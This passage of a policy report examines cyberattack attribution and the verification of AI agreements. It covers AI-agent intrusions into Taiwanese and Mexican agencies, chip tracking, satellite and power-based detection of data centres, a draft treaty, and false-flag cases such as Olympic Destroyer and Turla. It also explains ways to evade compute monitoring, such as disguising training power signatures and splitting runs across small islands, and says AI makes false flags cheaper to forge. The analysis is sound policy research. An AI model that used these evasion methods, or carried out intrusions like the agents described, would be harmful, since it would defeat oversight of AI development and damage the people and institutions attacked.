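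Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed on 13 August that AI-assisted attacks from overseas had targeted government agencies, and said the agencies had handled them (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Experts suspected China, but Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that neither the Taiwanese government nor Dream would confirm where the attackers came from.

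The most specific public clue is the language of the files. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* notes that the attackers' internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Simplified Chinese is also standard in Singapore. Any modern language model can write it on request, so it is easier to fake than the Spanish slang in Careto's code. But attackers who didn't expect anyone to read their archive had no reason to fake it.

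Another security company, Tenable, weighs three explanations in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*: a Chinese state operation, a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, and a false flag. Tenable favors the contractor or patriotic hacker, with the state a close second. It notes that only Dream has published an analysis of the archive, and that no other company has confirmed a link to a particular Chinese state body.

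AI explains only part of this uncertainty. When people do the hacking, investigators have the same trouble telling a contractor from its government, as the QTFY case showed. The agents mostly used familiar techniques against weak passwords and badly configured systems, and human intruders who did the same would also have been hard to identify. But four days of human typing might have revealed some personal habits. The agents revealed fewer, and they ran on software that anyone could obtain.

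Tenable also offers some evidence of convergence outside the laboratory. In July, security researchers at Unit 42 described an individual Chinese-speaking operator who used Hermes and the open-weight model DeepSeek to look for vulnerable systems. Tenable compared this operator with the Taiwan attackers and with JADEPUFFER, which had used an AI agent to extort money from a database's owner. It found strikingly similar capabilities but no sign of a connection between the three, and thinks the free tools they have in common explain the similarity. Tenable, which sells security products, summarises the comparison without publishing the profiles behind it. Attackers with similar capabilities can still leave different traces, and Tenable treated the three as separate attackers.

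Unit 42 placed the lone operator in Zhuhai, China, with moderate confidence. The operator had misconfigured Hermes and exposed an entire workspace to the internet, including target lists, passwords for online services and records of the agent's sessions. In both cases, most of what investigators know comes from files the attackers failed to protect.

### More possible culprits

AI gives attackers some of the skills that investigators used to treat as a sign of state involvement. CSIS cites an assessment by CrowdStrike that groups with moderate resources gain the most, because they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to work quickly. Beginners often can't spot the model's mistakes, and the best state groups could already do most of the work themselves.

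In 2025 and 2026, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The operator directed every stage, but CSIS judges that they achieved far more than they could have without AI. Trend Micro, drawing on leaked conversations with the AI agent, counts six government entities breached between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, in what appear to be the same intrusions. A few years ago, investigators who saw that many break-ins in nine days would reasonably have suspected a team. In September 2026, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state (Townsend 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

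A larger pool lowers the odds before investigators look at any clues. They gave Heron starting odds of 1:4. If other attackers carry out twice as many intrusions of this kind and Heron carries out no more, those odds fall to 1:8. With widespread imitation as well, the final odds are 1/8 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

Heron can use AI too, though. Lee cites a Bloomberg report that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they handed work to DeepSeek and other open models. If Heron and its rivals all double their attacks, the starting odds stay at 1:4 and the probability stays at 43%. The pool of suspects matters only if weaker attackers gain faster than strong ones, which CrowdStrike expects to happen.

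Some abilities remain scarce. An AI model could probably help with much of the programming for another Stuxnet, but not with obtaining centrifuges to test it on. But for data theft and ordinary break-ins, skill is weaker evidence of a state's involvement than it used to be, so a government accused of such an attack can more plausibly blame a lone hacker.

AI has much less effect on evidence from outside the victim's network. The payment trail in the Heron case, which has a likelihood ratio of 10, would still raise the probability from 27% to 79%. An intelligence service that can see such a payment would be somewhat less confident because of AI but could still make a case. A small state or a security company with only the hospital's logs would remain at 27%.

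## The view that AI agreements should rest on chips, sites and people

The investigators in the Heron case worked from traces that an intruder could copy or leave out. Supporters of the fourth view would write AI agreements so that governments seldom have to rely on such traces. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them, a lot of electricity, and people to run it all. If Astria finds an undeclared data centre in Boravia, it knows that Boravia's government has to explain it.

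That holds only if Boravia has promised to prevent banned training by anyone on its territory, not just by its own government. States that would refuse to make such a promise about hackers might make one about data centres, which are much easier to police than a hacker with a laptop.

The most detailed version of the idea is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure a run's size. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

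According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, verifiers enforcing such a limit have to check that the chips they know about are doing what the owners claim, and that nobody has a large stock of chips the verifiers don't know about.

### Finding hidden sites

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing (mainly by satellite), energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The paper calls all five "national technical means", though in arms control the term usually covers only a state's own remote sensing, such as satellites and signals collection.

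Satellites can find data centres by their cooling equipment, but this works well only for big ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

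Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but none below. This is a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Wasil and colleagues point out that a government can also put a site underground, pump its heat into a large body of water or build it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

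Electricity records narrow the search, because AI chips run day and night while most businesses use much less power after closing time. Smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run all night, so inspectors would still need to visit a site with a high, steady load to find out what is there. Customs and bank records may show that somebody has bought far more chips than the declared sites need, unless the buyer used shell companies or a local manufacturer.

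### Tracking the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Several data centres can train one model together, so a search for one giant building might miss them. Advanced chips, however, can be made by only a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to print the circuits.

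The simplest way to track chips is to count them at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers around the world, and a fast enough answer would prove that it was near that server. This method requires new chips or an extra processor beside each old one. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can send answers from somewhere else.

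Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. They expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

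If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the stock of unaccounted-for chips would at least stop growing. It would also age, and most AI chips are useful for only a few years.

### Checking what known chips are doing

A room full of chips looks the same whether the chips are being used to answer users' questions or to train a banned model. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, three of them technical. Each layer could in principle detect violations on its own.

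The chips could log their own activity, which would give inspectors the clearest view. But inspectors would have to trust hardware that the other side controls, and insecure chips might need replacing. Devices on the network cables could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Or inspectors could install power meters and other sensors, estimate how much computing the site did, and see whether the declared work adds up to that amount. They would check the declarations by rerunning samples of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

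Suppose a Boravian site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors confirm that declared work used 7 million of them. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the other 200,000 chip-hours could supply about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is below the draft treaty's limit for a training run, but two months of such gaps would exceed it. Inspectors who accept a small gap each month could therefore miss a banned run that Boravia spreads over a few months.

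Power meters may also make it possible to detect training directly. Chips training a model work in step, computing at full power and then pausing to exchange results roughly once a second, while chips serving users have no common rhythm. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would be difficult to tell the two apart by power use if the operator was trying to hide the training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, are more hopeful. On simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes and falsely flagged 1% of sites that were only serving users.

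They then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only drastically varying the amount of computing in each step worked, and it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. These are strong results, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre, and other jobs with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

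*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a short code and a time for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner must later show that the declared work matches the record. Like the power meter, the device only works at sites that inspectors already know about.

Most of this technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers have made much more progress. The draft treaty relies on an estimate that chip security able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of development, but argue that physical access can often replace them. If no other method works, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

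### Asking the people who work there

The other three layers in the report by Baker and colleagues are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, all of which depend on people. Governments could begin all three soon because they require no new technology, but it is much less clear how well they work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those people lie.

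A government could also stop its engineers from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to make contact first. The draft treaty would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak.

A whistleblower may be mistaken, or may be lying for a rival government. The same is true of human sources in a hacking case, but a tip about a building is much easier to check. If an engineer reports 5,000 chips in a warehouse outside the Boravian capital, somebody can go and look.

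### The draft treaty of November 2025

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction, wrote the draft. No government has adopted it, and it goes much further than anything the United States and China have agreed. It requires approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of attached memory, to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned size of 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would need less than 12 days.

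The United States and China would initially form a two-member Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would collect declarations, track chips and coordinate inspections. Each country would run its own verification effort using its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, unfiltered, so neither would have to trust the body's judgment. Any member could pass intelligence to the body, but none would have to.

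Each party would use national technical means to check on the others, and would promise not to interfere with the others' means or deliberately hide things from them. The draft defines these means to include "cyber" capabilities as well as satellites. It requires any use of them to respect international law, but lawyers disagree about whether that permits hacking. If Astria broke into a Boravian data centre to check what Boravia was training, the intrusion would look much like an attempt to steal the model. Boravia would then have to work out who the intruder was and what they wanted, which is the problem physical checks were meant to avoid.

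If a party has credible information about a violation, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

This procedure could partly solve the problem of secret evidence. Astria's intelligence service would have to give the council some reason to suspect the warehouse, but it wouldn't have to prove its case with intercepts that it can't publish. If inspectors found 5,000 chips there, other governments could judge that evidence for themselves.

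The weak point is the requirement that the council agree unanimously, because it would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own site. The other country would learn only a little from the refusal, since a government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets.

### Which violations still need attribution

Chip counts and site visits can check only some of the promises states might make to each other. The table lists seven possible violations.

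| Violation | What others observe | Is the actor already known? | What remains to be attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centre | Cooling equipment, power use, missing chips or a tip from an employee | Usually: the state where it stands | The real owner, if a shell company or foreign government is behind it |
| Oversized training run at a declared site | Power readings, logs or network records that don't fit the declared work | Yes: the site's operator and host state | Little, except perhaps which customer ordered it |
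| Rented computing abroad | Usage and payment records at the cloud company | Partly: the cloud company and host state | The real customer and any government behind the customer |
| Theft of model files | Unusual copying, or later a suspiciously similar model | No | The whole chain from machine to person, organisation and state |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI project | Broken equipment, corrupted data or failed training | No, unless the saboteur announces it | Whether it was sabotage at all, and then who did it |
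| Banned AI-run cyber operation | An intrusion with signs that an AI agent ran it | No | Who started the agent, on whose orders, and whether people or AI ran the operation |
| Military action without human involvement | The attack itself | Usually | Not the state, but whether a person approved the attack |

The case for physical checks is strongest in the first two rows. Rented computing is an intermediate case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a customer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting limit. Under the draft, rented chips in member states would be monitored like any others, so inspectors might be able to stop a banned run in a Dorian data centre before they knew who had paid for it. But they would have to trace the customer to penalise Boravia.

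Physical checks help less with stolen model files. They might stop a thief from training the stolen model much further, because that can take a lot of chips. But running a finished model takes far fewer, and counting chips doesn't show who copied the files.

The draft makes an unusual exception for sabotage. As a last resort, it lets members use cyber operations, or even military force, to stop somebody from building superintelligence. The attacker must issue a public statement at the start or "as soon as security permits", so a state that follows this rule identifies itself as the attacker. Until someone issues a statement, the victim has to consider both treaty members and everyone else as possible attackers.

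The drafters also suggest smaller steps towards the full treaty, starting with a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Counting chips can't show whether they are keeping that promise. Even a plan built mainly on physical checks would therefore begin with a commitment whose verification depends on attribution. Wasil and colleagues likewise cover unauthorised training and data centres and leave the detection of banned uses of AI to later research.

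### Why most alarms can be false

Physical checks make mistakes too. Suppose that Boravia has 200 sites large enough to matter, and that two of them are breaking the agreement. A first check flags 90% of sites that are in violation and 5% of those that aren't. On average it will flag:

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 sites in violation

198 × 0.05 = 9.9 honest sites

Only 1.8 of the 11.7 alarms, or about 15%, are real. A government that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong more than five times in six, even though the check catches nine in ten violators. This happens because honest sites outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1.

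If inspectors then apply a second, independent check of the same quality to the flagged sites, it confirms 1.8 × 0.90 = 1.62 of the real violations and 9.9 × 0.05 = 0.495 of the false alarms. The share of real violations among the remaining alarms rises to 1.62/2.115, or about 77%. But a violator now escapes if either check misses it, so the chance of catching one falls from 90% to 81%.

The checks have to be independent for the same reason that clues do. If the first check flagged an honest cold store because it uses power day and night, a second check based on the heat it gives off will probably flag it too. If the second check repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, 5.94 honest sites remain on the list and only about 21% of the alarms are real. An employee's account or a record of chip sales would be a better second check, because a cold store is unlikely to have bought thousands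 of AI chips.

The results from Kimpson and colleagues look much better for a single day's test. With 87% detection and 0.1% false alarms, testing the 200 sites once would produce about 1.7 real alarms and 0.2 false ones, so about 90% of the alarms would be real. But if inspectors ran the test every day, the 198 honest sites would produce about 72 false alarms a year.

A false alarm is usually less serious here than a false accusation of hacking, because inspectors who find only frozen fish at a flagged site can apologise and leave. The first check produces about 12 alarms, so Boravia could allow a visit to every flagged site within the draft's limit of 20. With 1,000 sites and the same two violations, there would be about 52 alarms, and inspectors would need a second check to decide which sites to visit.

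### Training in small pieces

The most serious objection is that a banned training run may not need a large site. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods divide the chips into groups, sometimes called islands, that work separately for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary over the internet.

Rahman (2026), who works at the same institute as the treaty's drafters, estimates the cost of evasion in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The simulations assume that the evader has two years, a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and islands with no more computing power than 16 H100s each. Two such islands could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 islands and $31 million, and 10²⁶ would take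 4,706 islands and $3.8 billion.

Evading this way also produces a worse model. Small islands have little memory, so the evader has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run about a fifth of the size.

Splitting up a run also brings back the problem of attribution. If inspectors find 16 chips behind a bakery in Doria, they know which government is responsible for the site. But Rahman warns that they may be unable to prove that the chips were part of a larger run. Even if they can prove it, they still have to find out who coordinated the run, possibly from another country.

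One reply is that even small islands use a noticeable amount of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling need about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. An island with its own meter would stand out because its electricity use hardly varies between day and night. Utilities already look for loads of this size. BC Hydro, in Canada, cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%, and Parshall estimates that each of the growers' sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

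An evader could instead hide an island behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much power as an island would. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need roughly 130 to 300 islands, depending on how much memory the evader could obtain. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections of these sites a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one island within two years. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

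Random inspections work less well for smaller runs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 13 islands, and inspectors would have to make over 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. By the same arithmetic, Rahman's two islands would require about 91,000 visits. Runs just above the draft's limit would therefore be the hardest for inspectors to find.

The two studies also give different estimates of how many islands an evader needs. Parshall estimates a few hundred for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, far fewer than Rahman's 4,706, partly because Parshall assumes a connection ten times faster and changed how Rahman's simulator penalises splitting up a run. If Rahman's estimate is closer to the truth, large evasions are much more expensive and easier to find.

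Another reply is that islands need hosts, electricians and repair workers, any of whom could become an informer. Suppose that 130 islands involve three people each, and that each of these 390 people has a 0.5% chance of talking in a given year. The chance that at least one of them talks that year is about 86%, compared with 5% for a secret project with ten insiders. But some hosts might believe they were renting space to an ordinary internet company, so they would have nothing to report.

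Parshall's calculation also assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity meters. That is reasonable when American regulators are looking for an American company. If Boravia's government is running the secret project, it can falsify the readings. The government may not need islands if it can hide a larger site on a military base. Other states would have to rely more on missing chips, informers and their own intelligence.

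### When software needs fewer chips

Better software could make these sites smaller still. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 14 in six years. That is below the draft's registration limit, and no satellite could find it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, physical detection could become impossible within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

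The technical body could lower the limits as software improved, but it would eventually be counting ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. They think this is feasible because few people have the skills, and they estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Verifiers would interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking such a ban.

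A research ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Their plan also relied on an August 2025 judgment that existing AI models could not do much to advance AI research. Today's models can, so besides interviewing researchers, inspectors would need to know what work the models were doing. The draft concedes that this is much harder to check than whether somebody is training a new model.

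## Whether false flags survive a full investigation

Counting chips can't show who stole a model's files or sabotaged a rival's AI project, so investigators would have to work from the traces the attackers left. A state that broke an agreement this way would have good reason to plant false traces that point to another country. The best-known attempts have failed, but nobody knows how many others worked.

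### Kinds of false flag

The easiest false flags to create are small details, such as a timestamp or a few words in a foreign language. Kaspersky's *Threat actors master false flags tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (2016) describes attackers who planted both. Some also planted malware to mislead investigators, or operated under the names of groups that did not exist.

An invented group needs little more than a name, a website and some social media accounts. In April 2015 attackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamist messages on its accounts as the "CyberCaliphate". Their claimed identity was easy to believe because France was still shaken by the murders at the magazine Charlie Hebdo that January. In June the security company FireEye reported that the CyberCaliphate's website shared infrastructure with APT28, and Western intelligence services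 now generally blame Russia.

Attackers can also invent a criminal culprit. NotPetya displayed a ransom note for $300 in bitcoin, but according to a US Department of Justice indictment, the attackers could not have restored the files of anyone who paid.

Imitating a real group can do more damage than inventing one. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out in The Cipher Brief that a victim may retaliate against whoever the attacker pretended to be. If an attacker posed as Boravia, Astria could easily impose sanctions on Boravia, which it couldn't do to an invented group.

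| Deception | What the deceiver needs | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted words, timestamps or settings | A few minutes and some knowledge of the group to be framed | Other parts of the same file that don't fit |
| Borrowed code or tools | A published or stolen copy, and time to adapt it | Habits that the real group doesn't have |
| Invented activists or criminals | A name, a website and a plausible grievance or ransom demand | Servers or malware that analysts have already linked to someone else |
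| Another group's servers | A successful break-in against that group, and its passwords or keys | Signs of two different operators on one system |

Most single clues are easy to fake, but making them agree is hard. Someone who copies Heron's code also has to match Heron's servers, usual targets and working habits, because one mismatch may make an analyst suspicious.

### Olympic Destroyer

Malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, around the time of the opening ceremony. It shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled ski lifts and gates at a nearby resort.

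North Korea was an obvious suspect, and several clues pointed to its Lazarus Group. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* found that the wiper, the component that erased files, resembled one from BlueNoroff, a set of malware that analysts attribute to Lazarus. Both Lazarus and the Olympic attackers also used passwords to unlock hidden parts of their programs. Cisco's research team, Talos, noticed a filename very similar to those in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which analysts also attribute to Lazarus.

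Talos had first compared the malware with NotPetya, and the Israeli company Intezer reported links to Chinese groups. Recorded Future declined to name a culprit. It pointed out that software can measure exactly how much code two programs share, but an expert has to work out what the overlap means.

The strongest clue was a hidden record called the Rich header. Microsoft's programming tools leave one in most programs they build, listing the tools used and how many pieces each contributed. On 13 February Kaspersky found that the wiper's header exactly matched one from BlueNoroff and no other file the company had seen, harmless or malicious. An analyst who assumed the header was genuine could have given the match a likelihood ratio in the thousands.

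But someone had copied the BlueNoroff header into the wiper by hand, and it did not match the rest of the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from 1998, while the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out. The program's opening instructions were of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When Kaspersky built an equivalent program with the 2010 version, its header was completely different from the one in the wiper.

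Kaspersky also found a second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack. It had a genuine header and shut computers down at once instead of waiting an hour. Kaspersky thinks the attackers made this version in a hurry and forgot to disguise it. Its timestamp was 10:42 GMT, which is 7:42 p.m. in Korea. Timestamps are easy to forge, but this one is probably genuine, because American prosecutors later said the attackers launched the wiper inside an IT contractor's network at about 7:42 p.m.

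The attackers' password habits also didn't match those of Lazarus, which protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, while the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". The politics didn't fit a North Korean attack either, because Kim Jong Un's sister attended the opening ceremony. *Cyber Attribution* (2020), a study based on interviews with British experts, recommends teaching technical analysts about politics so they notice this kind of inconsistency.

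The forged header now suggested that Lazarus was innocent, because the group had genuine headers of its own and little reason to fake one. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had framed itself clumsily so that everyone would acquit it, but thought this unlikely because the plan would have depended on researchers finding the forgery.

None of this identified the real attackers. They had used some of the same commercial services as APT28, but Kaspersky, itself a Russian company, left open whether APT28 was responsible or somebody was framing it too. The analyst Michael Matonis got further by ignoring the malware's code and tracing the domains and addresses connected with the attack. The journalist Andy Greenberg describes in *Meet GRU Unit 74455* (2019) how these led Matonis to a fake login page from a phishing campaign during the 2016 American election.

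The October 2020 indictment of six officers from GRU Unit 74455 alleges that they spent months before the attack studying Lazarus's malware to imitate it, and that they logged in to a server in Moscow on the night of the attack to read news of the damage. It dates their preparations for the malware attack to 4 December 2017, the day before the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's team over doping. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95% or more, and said the unit had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

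Prosecutors could not have learned from the victims' logs what the officers studied. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) thanks Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter, Britain's intelligence services and South Korea, among others, for their help. No court has tested the charges at trial. Still, Kaspersky's work on the header, Matonis's chain of domains and the prosecutors' evidence are different enough that a single planted clue could hardly explain them all.

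### Turla's Iranian tools

The Olympic attackers planted a false clue, and the rest of the file contradicted it. Turla, a hacking group that most researchers think is Russian, left clues that were misleading but genuine.

In January 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that Turla was using two spying tools called Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019 the NCSC and the NSA announced that the tools were very likely Iranian. According to the NCSC, Turla got them by breaking into the systems of the hackers who owned them. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) cites the security company Symantec for the name of the Iranian group, APT34.

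Turla first tried the tools on victims it had already infected with Snake, its own malware, according to Threatpost's *Turla Compromises, Infiltrates Iranian APT Infrastructure*. It then scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for a back door associated with the tools, and tried to get in wherever it found one. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) reports that Turla also took over APT34's control servers and used them to deliver its own malicious code. A victim who traced that code would therefore have found a real Iranian server.

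The agencies separated the two groups partly by looking at who had connected to each implant, a hidden program that lets an intruder back in. NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019) reports that servers linked to Turla had installed and run some implants, while addresses linked to Iranian groups had connected to others. In some cases, an Iranian address appeared to have installed an implant that a Turla server later used. Connecting required the right cryptographic keys, so Turla must have had them.

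The same sequence would fit two allies sharing their tools. The agencies judged that the Iranians very likely didn't know what Turla was doing, according to Infoblox's *Turla APT Exploits Iranian APT Tools* (2019). Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, which may depend on intelligence from inside one of the two groups.

Turla may not have been trying to frame anybody. The agencies described its aim as reaching more victims, and the misleading trail was a by-product of the access. Investigators could also have made the opposite mistake of blaming Russia for an Iranian intrusion. For almost two years after the NCSC's January 2018 report, someone who found Neuron on a network might have known it only as a Turla tool.

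### Why genuine servers are harder to see through

Kaspersky exposed the forged header by comparing it with the rest of the program. That method doesn't work on a hijacked server, because Iranian hackers did rent the server, configure it and attack other people from it. To find out that somebody else is now using it, investigators need either evidence of the second operator, such as another group's malware on the same machine, or a view of the traffic going into the server. The victim's own logs may not contain either one.

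Suppose the malware in the Astrian hospital reports to a server that only Heron is known to use. Investigators would expect this in 40% of Heron's intrusions and 0.5% of other people's, a likelihood ratio of 80. This evidence alone would raise the odds that Heron was responsible from 1:4 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%.

Now suppose Doria's intelligence service has taken over Heron's servers, and one in twenty intrusions by anyone other than Heron runs through them. The 0.5% becomes about 5.5%, the ratio falls to about 7, and the probability that Heron did it is only about 65%. The investigators could not tell from the hospital's logs which calculation was right. An intelligence service already inside Heron's network might see the Dorians there.

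Few groups could do what Turla did, because it requires breaking into a competent intelligence service's systems and staying there unnoticed. A group would also lose the disguise as soon as the owners changed their keys. But a state able to steal another country's best AI model might well manage it.

### Do false flags usually fail?

TV5Monde, Olympic Destroyer and the Turla operation are known as false flags because somebody exposed them. A false flag that worked would be recorded as a solved case and attributed to the wrong country, so it would be missing from any list of false flags.

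Suppose ten of the attacks that governments and companies have attributed carried false flags. Whether investigators saw through nine of the ten or only three, the public would know only about the ones that failed. The failure rate among known false flags is therefore 100%, whatever the true rate is.

One better reason to think that false flags are difficult is that deceivers don't know what investigators will check, as Kaspersky points out. A clue must be obvious enough for someone to find but not so obvious that nobody believes it. The Olympic attackers bet that somebody would examine a part of the file that few analysts knew about. Kaspersky examined it, but thought the match "seemed too good to be true".

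False flags also become harder to sustain over time. A deception from 2015 has had to survive more than a decade of leaks, defectors and rival researchers looking for errors. Bateman found no American government attribution that later proved wrong, which is some evidence that few false flags have deceived Washington.

However, the false flags known to have failed were in cases that attracted enormous attention. At least half a dozen security companies studied Olympic Destroyer, and several governments investigated it. After a break-in at a provincial hospital, a single contractor may have a week to write a report and could easily miss that a header was copied. A forged detail probably won't fool a capable state that investigates fully. There isn't enough evidence to say the same about hijacked servers.

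Researchers could test more directly whether false flags survive a full investigation by staging intrusions, planting false evidence in some, and giving the logs to analysts who don't know which are which. The results would still slightly overstate how often investigators catch false flags in real cases, because analysts in an exercise expect to be tricked.

A false flag doesn't have to last to be useful. The CyberCaliphate story held up for two months, when the French were most afraid of another terrorist attack. The Olympic attackers may have wanted to cause confusion as much as to implicate North Korea, and within days researchers were publishing conflicting leads. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* quotes the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk telling reporters, "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible." He feared that companies would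 make many mistakes and people would stop trusting them.

That was too pessimistic about Olympic Destroyer. A few weeks after the attack, American officials told the Washington Post that Russian military spies were responsible. The formal charges took another two and a half years, but the false flag probably explains little of that delay if the officials already knew. The doubt it created may last longer, because any government accused of an attack can now point to the GRU's framing of North Korea and plausibly say that it has been framed too.

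An AI agreement could be vulnerable to even a short deception. If Astria has to decide within a week whether a theft justifies leaving the agreement, a false flag that takes a month to expose could still mislead it.

### What AI makes cheaper

Most of the GRU officers' mistakes were inconsistencies. They copied a header that didn't fit the program, chose a password unlike any that Lazarus used, and forgot to disguise a version they made in a hurry. With very little effort, forgers could use an AI model to compare their forgery with a group's published malware and check every new version for such mismatches. Forged code and language should therefore become more consistent, even though the agents in the *Synthetic APTs* experiment did not yet imitate their assigned groups very convincingly.

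Better forgeries could still fail because a model that learns about Heron from published reports will reproduce only the habits those reports describe. Investigators who have kept some of Heron's other habits secret can check for them, and may become suspicious if an intrusion shows all the published habits but none of the secret ones. But security companies publish these details to help others defend themselves, so withholding them leaves some people less protected.

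AI can't give a forger another state's history of operations. If Heron paid for a server three years ago and used it to attack two banks, the hosting company and the banks have records of this, and a model can't create those records after the fact. AI also can't give Boravia a motive for attacking a hospital, although a patient forger can wait until Boravia has one.

AI agents may, however, make it easier to take over another group's servers. Agents that can break into a ministry can also break into a hacking group's machines, and hackers don't always protect these well. Anyone who found the passwords that the Zhuhai operator left exposed could probably have used them to pose as that operator. If such thefts become common, servers and accounts will become weaker evidence.

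### Language models as judges of false flags

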